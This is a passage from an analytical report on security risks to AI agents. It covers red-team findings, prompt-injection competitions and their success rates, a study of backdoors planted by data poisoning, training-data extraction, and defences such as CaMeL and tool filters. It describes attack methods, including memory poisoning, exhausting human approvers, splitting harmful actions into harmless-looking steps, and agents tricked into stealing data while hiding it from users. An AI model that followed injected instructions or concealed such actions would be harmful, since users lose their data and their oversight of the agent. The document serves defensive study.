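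OWASP's general reply is that the score should be only one input into an organisation's decisions. It expects system owners to explain how critical their systems are, and is developing a companion method that uses decision trees to turn scores into choices for a particular organisation. These additions could account for the number of users and the value of the data. For now, AIVSS is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement, because an assessor who works through its ten factors will probably notice powerful tools or long-term memory that a CVSS score alone would not reveal.

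### What red teams found

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, draws on more direct observation from twelve months of red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The first version of the taxonomy, from April 2025, relied mainly on interviews and threat modelling. It separated failures that are new to agents, such as agent impersonation, from older ones that agents amplify, such as prompt injection through outside content.

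This distinction is close to the one between a vulnerability and an exacerbator. Memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information or instructions in an agent's stored memory, belongs to the older group. Microsoft's red teams often combined it with prompt injection. One successful injection was enough to affect later sessions, because the agent saved the instruction. Persistent memory therefore makes a successful injection more harmful, even if it doesn't make the first injection easier.

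The new version adds seven categories of failure. One covers attacks made through a tool's written description, without changing the program code. In another, an attacker introduces misleading material early in a long session to influence later decisions. No single step looks suspicious, so a defender has to analyse the whole session, which most of the systems Microsoft tested could not do.

The red teams exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They tired reviewers with repeated requests, or broke a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. They also exploited agents that decided case by case whether to ask for approval. In several tests, an outside message led to a serious result, such as data theft, without any human action after someone had started the agent. This casts doubt on the AIVSS autonomy rating, which is 0 if a person is always in the loop,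 even if an attacker can easily get around that person.

Microsoft describes the frequency of these failures in words, such as "very high", so its findings don't provide an attack success rate. Red teams also look for the most promising route into each system rather than sampling routes at random. Their results are good evidence that skilled attackers can exploit memory and weak approval processes in deployed agents. To learn how much either condition adds to the risk, testers would have to attack the same agent with and without it.

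### A survey of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 types of AI risk, but each expert rated the severity of only those they said they knew about.

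For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Experts did this once for a future with no additional AI-specific safeguards and once for a future with "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

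One of the 24 risks was attacks on AI systems through flaws in the systems themselves, their development tools or their hardware, and 103 participants claimed expertise in it. It was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, but even with pragmatic safeguards, the experts' average probability that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 was between 5% and 10%. Every risk was at 5% or more in that scenario, and five others were above 10%. The experts considered finance and insurance highly vulnerable to such attacks. They also considered the attacks one of only a few risks that seriously threaten the companies that supply computing power and data, whose failure could affect many AI systems at once.

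Experts estimated a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks without additional safeguards. That category covers people who use AI to attack others, so the figure is little evidence about attacks on AI systems.

Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The participants were specialists in AI risk without proven records as forecasters, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. A more basic limitation for threat exacerbators is that the experts compared types of risk and sectors of the economy, but did not estimate how the danger would change if a system had more users or weaker controls.

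Saeri and colleagues found that experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the typical rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% for "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly exposed. The definition of consensus probably explains part of the gap. It required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the ratings must be 5, which is already close to the 60% threshold, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require half the ratings to be 3.

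### Votes and incidents

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks in software built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, published on 3 August, the project also used records of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). The list's founder, Steve Wilson, says in OWASP's announcement that the project tested its community's expertise against thousands of them.

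The announcement doesn't give the weights, but the security company ReversingLabs reports that votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for one-quarter. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and 6,639 of them had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort by type. The project leaders gave votes more weight because they feared that one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a one-quarter weight for incidents enough to move a risk up or down when the votes and the incident data differed widely.

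SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the resulting order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (text stored as numbers for searching), and improper output handling. Unbounded consumption means uncontrolled use of computing resources, which can exhaust a budget or make a service unavailable.

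Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's top ten LLM risks because of the votes it received. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that, according to OWASP, incidents alone would have left it off the list. OWASP says few clear cases reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop prompt injection. This is plausible, and a company may also have little reason to publish an attack on its own assistant. But one could make the same argument about a low count for any risk that experts fear. To test it, OWASP would need to know how many attempts defenders blocked and how many successful attacks went unreported.

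Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the list's compilers as saying that the disagreements between votes and data "taught us more than the agreements did". Practitioners ranked misinformation low, but it appeared often in the records, which was the reverse of the pattern for prompt injection.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, which is the result most directly relevant to threat exacerbators. An agent has excessive agency if it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, so this listed risk is really a set of exacerbators. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, says in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this entry. However, the incident data came partly from a database of AI harms in general, so it probably mixes accidents with attacks. Companies have also deployed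 many more agents, which would produce more incidents even if each agent were no more dangerous than before.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees that less agency is safer. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency could leave an organisation less secure. This could be true of an agent that maintains software, but it is a weak reason to let the hospital's assistant send messages without approval, because that permission doesn't help it repair anything.

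### What agreement can establish

Microsoft's red teams and OWASP's voters and incident records all suggest that an agent's permissions and the quality of human oversight matter. This agreement is stronger evidence if the experts had separate sources of information. OWASP warns that its separate top ten for AI agents derives from the risk categories in AIVSS, so it should not count as independent support for them. Bargury, who welcomed the new ranking of excessive agency, also helps lead AIVSS, and his company sells security for agents. The experts may still be right, but people who attend the same meetings and read the same reports can make the same mistakes.

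If the errors of the 103 security experts in the Delphi study had a correlation of 0.3, the formula for correlated forecasters implies that their average would be only about as accurate as the average of three independent experts. The actual correlation is unknown. The Delphi method may reduce some shared errors because anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But showing experts one another's answers can spread a mistake.

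Averaging experts' rankings can also hide disagreement. In December 2025, OWASP asked AIVSS contributors to rank the ten types of risk in its scoring system. The average scores differed by at most 31% of the possible range, which OWASP took as support for its view that the risks are tightly connected. But random rankings would produce averages even closer together. The survey results also conflict with the document's main list, which OWASP says is in descending order of severity as experts assessed it. Contributors ranked manipulation of an agent's goals near the top and cascading failures near the bottom, while the main list puts cascading failures third and goal manipulation last.

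Expert agreement is most useful for deciding what to examine first. Specialists have seen systems and attacks that never appear in public records, so a condition that many of them independently mention is a good candidate for testing. Their agreement is much weaker evidence of how much a condition increases the likelihood or harm of attacks. A forecaster who gives many attacks a 10% chance of succeeding can check whether about 10% of them succeed. Attack data could not show that an AIVSS score of 8.4 should have been 7.4 unless someone had first linked scores to attack rates or sizes of loss.

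## Experiments on scale: attempts, data and model size

Experiments can supply some of the attack rates that expert scores lack. Researchers have separately varied the number of attempts an attacker makes, the amount of training data, and the size of the model. More attempts help attackers, but less than they would if the attempts were independent. A larger training set gives surprisingly little protection against data poisoning. Larger models memorise more of their training data, but they are not consistently easier to fool with prompt injection.

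### Public attack competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people win money for making AI agents misbehave. It held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Nearly 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, including a medical assistant that was supposed to keep other patients' records private. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and participants got each one to carry out every forbidden behaviour.

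Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions with indirect injections, which reach an agent through outside material such as a web page, and in 5.7% of sessions where they typed to the agent directly. Participants chose their own methods, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the nearly fivefold gap suggests that outside material is a serious problem for agents that have to read it.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios when given ten. These rates are far above 3% because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

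*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder goal. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

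These rates probably overstate the danger from a single real attempt. Participants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers seldom know. They also divided their effort unevenly among models, and a few skilled people produced many of the successes. Several authors work for companies whose models were tested, although participants did not know which model they were attacking.

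An average success rate also doesn't show how successes are distributed across scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but Opus 4.5 was probably also much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others.

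Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty that pays people to report prompt injection flaws in agents in commercial use, which should be a more realistic test than a simulated deployment.

### A measured curve

AI developers publish similar figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results of one Gray Swan benchmark that uses strong attacks. The table compares those results with two simple calculations. The first assumes every attempt independently has a 4.7% chance of success. The second assumes the model is immune in 37% of scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the rest.

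| Attempts | Measured success rate | Independent attempts | Immune in 37% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The first calculation is close after ten attempts but badly wrong after 100. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for harmful requests in jailbreak data. The second calculation allows for this and fits well, but its two assumptions come from the first and last rows, so only the middle row tests it. Three measurements are also too few to show whether the resistant scenarios are immune or just very hard.

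Attacks may also resemble one another. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If one attack from such a group fails, the others are more likely to fail too, so 100 attempts may test far fewer than 100 different ideas.

A hospital should therefore be careful with a figure like 63%. If the second calculation is right, at least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed against an assistant in a vulnerable scenario, and all of them will fail in a resistant one. The 63% then mostly reflects uncertainty about which scenario the hospital has.

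The gap was even wider for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200, without extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 79% after eight. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the setting can matter more than the number of attempts. The graphical-interface test was probably small, since 78.6% matches 11 out of 14 and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in a later test of the same kind.

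### Newer models and short tests

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. On the older Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 0.1% after one attempt and near zero after 100, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the model's results. TechFeed reports that a harder benchmark then replaced the old one because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score.

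Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives rates on the new benchmark of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The other developers' models may have had different safeguards during the test, so the comparison is not exact.

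Fable 5.1's results match the formula for independent attempts almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that the attempts were independent. The benchmark recorded only five successes in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%, which implies a 1.0% chance of success after 15 independent attempts. If all five had come from one of the 37 scenarios, and the runs were spread evenly across scenarios, the 15-attempt figure would still have been about 0.9%. Fifteen attempts are too few to distinguish the two cases, so the test can't show what would happen after 100 or 1,000.

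The rates also depend heavily on the attacks in the benchmark. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. By then the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the test also allowed the system to pass some requests to an older model.

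### Better attacks and more victims

Improving an attack can matter far more than repeating it. Anthropic tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results in training. One version made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With no extra safeguards, 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the scenarios. If every attempt had had an independent 2.68% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in nearly all 40.

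Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Like the earlier version, it made 200 attempts per scenario, but 90.93% of them succeeded, including at least one in each of the 40 scenarios. The success rate was 34 times as high, and because the number of attempts was the same, the increase came entirely from better attacks. Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive because Shade was trained on the same scenarios it was tested in. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and each failed attempt may expose them.

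A successful attack is more valuable when more people use the same assistant. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its hidden instruction. At the 0.5% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker would need 200 attempts on average to find one attack that works. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on models in the Claude and GPT families. If an attack with a 50% chance of working again reached 1,000 identical assistants, it might compromise 500. Real inboxes and tasks vary more than the competition's fixed scenarios, so the true number would probably be lower.

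Restricting the number of attempts gives an organisation only limited protection, because an attacker can practise on their own account with the same commercial model and send the organisation only the attack that works. Practising on a different model may help too. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a model anyone can download, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat a robust model are therefore harder to find but more useful against other systems.

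### Why more training data doesn't dilute poison

A larger training set would seem to dilute poisoned data. Earlier experiments often assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training set, such as 0.1%. For a model that learns from 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which few attackers could plant.

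Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data. To separate the effect of data quantity from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

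The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Here, the intended behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on models of every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so diluting them more than twentyfold gave no clear protection.

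Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to make a model unlearn its response to it. This would explain why changing the amount of clean data made little difference even when model size stayed the same.

A larger training set may even help the attacker if the developer builds it by collecting more of the web. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 poisoned pages. A developer who collects a random 10% of the web would get about 100 of them, which was too few in the experiment, while one who collects 25% would get about 250, which was enough. Filtering could work better than dilution because it reduces the number of poisoned documents. A filter that removed 60% of the poisoned pages would leave the second developer with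 about 100, although the attacker could respond by planting more.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model for particular tasks. They poisoned the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that the models would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate. Compliance with harmful requests is closer to a harm that an attacker would want, but the attack requires access to fine-tuning data, which is probably harder to get than the ability to post on the public web.

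### What the poisoning result leaves open

The main experiment tested a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. An attacker would gain more from an agent that leaks records only when a certain doctor uses it. Such a behaviour might need more than 250 examples, and the number might grow with the size of the model or the training set. Souly and colleagues name this as an open question. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which was small by the standards of leading developers.

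It is also unclear whether the backdoors would survive the training that follows pretraining, when developers train models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The study did not test backdoors from pretraining against a realistic version of that process. A second backdoor in the study made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data, with no clear pattern.

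Given this result, a developer can no longer assume that a huge training set is safe just because an attacker controls only a tiny fraction of it. But the experiment does not estimate how likely it is that someone will poison a commercial model in a way that harms its users.

### Larger models memorise more

The ability to learn from few examples also affects training data extraction, which works only on text the model has memorised. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Each relationship was log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in one of these quantities adds roughly the same amount of memorisation. The effect of size was also clear in other families of models, but the effect of repetition was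 less consistent because of peculiarities in the training sets.

*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of early research, adds that larger models memorise passages after seeing them fewer times and forget less afterwards. It also reports that removing duplicates from the training data can reduce memorisation up to tenfold while improving the model.

Research from 2025 mostly supports these findings. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on passages from books that appeared between one and 128 times in the training data. The smallest model needed about 64 repetitions before it could reproduce much of a passage word for word, and larger models needed fewer. A document that appears 30 times may therefore be fairly safe in a small model but recoverable from a large one.

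*Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, found that a tenfold increase in size made exact memorisation nearly five times as common. Given 135 tokens of a passage, a model with 1.3 billion parameters correctly produced the next 15 tokens for 0.32% of passages, while one with 13 billion did so for 1.56%. In another family of models, the largest memorised less than a smaller one, which the paper tentatively attributes to instability.

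Larger models thus appear more vulnerable to extraction, but these percentages don't directly measure how many secrets an attacker could steal. Much of the text that appears many times online, such as software licences, is already public. The tests also gave each model the exact beginning of a passage. An attacker who has the first 135 tokens of a patient's record already knows a lot about the patient, and one who doesn't may recover much less. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model can also change how many times a record appears in the data more easily than it can change the model's size.

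### Capability and resistance to prompt injection

A more capable model might resist prompt injection better because it is better at recognising suspicious instructions, or worse because it is better at following instructions of any kind. Most leading developers don't publish their models' sizes, so researchers usually compare resistance with scores on difficult tests instead.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found little consistent connection between a model's size or capability and its robustness to attacks. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but it was not proportionally more robust. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two models had similar capabilities.

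Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates in their competition with models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. More capable models were slightly more resistant, with a correlation of −0.31, but with only 13 models, a correlation that strong could easily occur by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with capability having a strong protective effect, no effect, or a modest harmful one.

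The pattern is clearer among models from one developer. In the same competition, the success rate was 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for the more capable Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. The system card that Schneier on Security quotes shows a similar pattern for GPT 5.6. After 15 attempts, the rate was 20.0% for Sol, the most capable variant, 30.4% for Terra, and 43.9% for Luna.

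Differences between developers can be larger. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested some of the developers' smaller models and found attack success rates of 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Training methods are a likely explanation, though the models also differ in age. Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant of the three, but it completed only 52.6% of its ordinary tasks during an attack, compared with 75.0% without one, so an attacker who failed to control it could still disrupt its work.

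Results for newer Claude models are less clear-cut. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in tests Anthropic published in September 2026, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards specific to prompt injection. Capability generally increases from left to right.

| Setting | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.30% | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 90.93% | 56.87% |
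| Graphical interface | 2.25% | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| Web browser | 0.28% | 2.09% | 2.64% |

The more capable models were safer in the graphical interface but apparently more vulnerable in the other tests. This is partly because Anthropic's systems pass some requests that look like hacking or dangerous biology to older models, a safeguard that made the whole system more vulnerable to the attacks tested. In the first coding test, the older Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in 2,826 such requests in the test with the stronger attacker.

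This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that went to Opus 4.8. Those requests triggered the safeguard because they looked suspicious, so they may have contained the more effective attacks. The older models also don't fully explain the browser results, since they accounted for only 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1. The other eight, in roughly 920 attempts, give a success rate of about 0.9%. That is still higher than Sonnet 5's rate, though both rates are based on very few successes.

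Evidence on reasoning time is also mixed. Attacks on Opus 5 in the graphical interface succeeded 0.18% of the time with extended reasoning and 3.57% without it. Against the stronger coding attacker, reasoning roughly halved the attack success rate for Sonnet 5 but slightly raised it for Opus 5. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally and made almost no difference for o3-mini.

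Of the three kinds of scale, the evidence for amplifying attacks in general is clearest for the number of attempts, and this effect compounds with the number of users. More training data can be extracted from larger models, and larger training sets mostly don't give the protection that developers might expect. Greater capability helps the defender most consistently among models from the same developer, but even there the setting can reverse the ranking. A hospital choosing a model would therefore learn more from tests in a setting like its own than from the model's size or general ability.

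## Experiments on data access and security controls

Removing an agent's access to private data, or its means of sending data out, prevents data theft regardless of how an attacker words the malicious text. Safeguards that try to recognise such text are less reliable, and determined attackers have bypassed most of those they targeted. Either approach can also stop an agent from doing its ordinary work, so to test them fairly, researchers have to count completed tasks as well as blocked attacks.

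### Three conditions in combination

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argued that it is dangerous for an agent to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three features can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it away. This kind of theft fails if any one feature is missing, just as the loss formula gives zero if any one factor is zero.

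The third feature is easy to overlook because almost any internet access provides it. An agent can leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave, but people who combine tools from different makers have no vendor to do this for them.

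Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the argument into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval. Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because his own version covered only data theft. An attacker who makes an agent delete files or pay a false invoice doesn't need a way to send data out.

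### Removing each element from an email assistant

Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant that summarises new email, searches the old inbox for context and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to gather private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack can work because the assistant has all three properties.

If the assistant reads email only from trusted senders, such as close friends, the spam never reaches the model. But an attacker who takes over a friend's account still gets through, and so does a malicious passage that a friend unknowingly forwards. The filter also has to cover email already in the inbox, which may include years-old messages from strangers. The user loses help with mail from new customers and other strangers, which may take the most time.

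Removing access to private data protects secrets best but makes the assistant least useful. An assistant that can't see the inbox could still answer questions sent to a public address, but it couldn't summarise messages or check what the user promised last week. Meta gives the example of an assistant in a test environment, where an injection would have no meaningful impact. In a comment posted as simonw, Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. For example, an assistant that sends mail from the user's real address could send phishing messages. The disagreement partly depends on whether a real email account counts as a sensitive system. If it does, this assistant still has all three properties.

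The remaining option is to restrict sending, either to approved recipients or to drafts that the user has checked. This usually removes the least functionality, because the assistant can still read and summarise everything, and that may be why vendors have preferred it. An injected instruction can still distort a summary, for example by recommending a fraudulent link. Users may also approve a bad draft without reading it. Meta itself mentions this failure, and Microsoft's red teams exploited it.

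An agent's properties can also change during a session. The hospital's assistant could look up a drug dose on the web and then permanently lose its external connections before opening a patient's record. A hidden instruction on the web page could no longer make the assistant send the record anywhere, but it could still affect what the assistant tells the doctor.

### What AgentDojo measured

This reasoning identifies thefts that become impossible, but not how often attacks succeed against an agent that keeps some of each property. Researchers measure that with test suites such as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. *AgentDojo* pairs 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising a day's appointments, with attackers' goals, such as transferring money to the attacker, to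 produce 629 test cases. Program code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal, because an injection might also fool a language model used as the judge.

Without added defences, GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks when nobody attacked and about 50% under attack. The attack was a fixed message made to look as if it came from the user, and it succeeded 48% of the time in one set of results and 58% in another. A detector that stopped the agent whenever it found a suspected prompt injection cut the success rate to about 8%, and a tool filter, which makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, cut it to 7.5%. But the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only 21% of its tasks under attack, compared with 56% with the tool filter.

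The tool filter works because many users' tasks only require reading, while the attackers' goals require sending or changing something. It can't help in the 17% of cases where the tools needed for the task are also sufficient for the attack. If attacks succeeded at the undefended rate in those cases and never in the others, the overall rate would be between 8% and 10%, close to the measured 7.5%. The filter therefore seems to remove the danger almost completely from some tasks and leave it unchanged in others, so a hospital can't judge the risk to its own task from the average alone.

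Exposure to untrusted text also seemed to help attacks succeed. Attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because attackers controlled much of the text the tools returned. The environments also differed in their tasks and goals, so this is not a controlled comparison.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Permission to use a tool is a coarse control. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an agent has permission to send email, and an injected instruction can make it send sensitive data in a plausible message.

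CaMeL, proposed in 2025, checks the data as well as the tool. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second model extracts information from the untrusted text but can't give instructions to the first. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

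Suppose a user asks the system to send the meeting notes to the address in Bob's latest message. An injected instruction in that message can't add a step, because the first model has already written the program, but it could still make the second model extract the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The labels let the policy block the notes from being sent, because the address came from an untrusted message and its owner is not one of the notes' permitted readers.

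*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded among the types of attack that CaMeL was designed to stop. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. It also doesn't prevent a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, and its designers found that information can leak indirectly, such as through errors that an attacker can trigger.

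The problem is harder when outside text has to determine the next step. If a user asks an assistant to read an email and add any meeting request to the calendar, the assistant has to act on what the email says. CaMeL asks the user for approval in such cases, which again relies on a reviewer who may be tired or careless.

### Harder tasks and newer defences

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan as it works. All 60 tasks in the paper's own suite do. Each of these also contains a helpful third-party instruction, such as a login prompt on a checkout page, so an agent that ignores every outside instruction will fail. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the suite's 560 attack cases.

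| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 27.6% | 52.2% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards text that looks like an injection | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | Discards text that looks like an injection | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Tool filter | Chooses tools in advance | 4.2% | 4.9% |
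| Progent | Sets and updates permissions for tools | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| DRIFT | Plans limits in advance and can revise them | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the steps in advance | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because the agent completed nothing, whether for the user or for an attacker. The tool filter reduced successful attacks by 89%, but it also reduced the amount of work completed by 91%. DRIFT had a better balance, reducing successful attacks by 98% and completed work by 51%, but few organisations would accept losing half the work.

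The comparison may be unfair to CaMeL, which is supposed to ask the user for confirmation on tasks of this kind. Li and colleagues told the agents to complete every task without asking. They attribute CaMeL's failure to its fixed plan, but a version that could ask for approval might have completed some tasks.

Training the model itself to resist injections preserved more of its ability to complete tasks. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 that Meta trained this way, completed 53.4% of tasks under attack, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, an older test, only 1.9% of attacks had succeeded, so a buyer who had seen only that result would have expected much better protection.

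A more recent design, *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), limits an agent's total activity as well as its individual actions. In the paper's example, an injected log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. RATION takes explicit limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment. It also learns from past runs how many tool calls, changes and tokens a similar task normally needs. If an agent exceeds any of these three thresholds, RATION pauses it and asks it to reconsider.

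By default, each threshold is set so that 95% of harmless past runs stay below it. If future tasks are similar, between 5% and 15% of ordinary runs will exceed at least one. A false alarm does little harm because the agent can continue after reconsidering, but a hijacked agent might continue too. The thresholds also wouldn't catch an attack that needs only one email, and stopping one would require an explicit limit on recipients.

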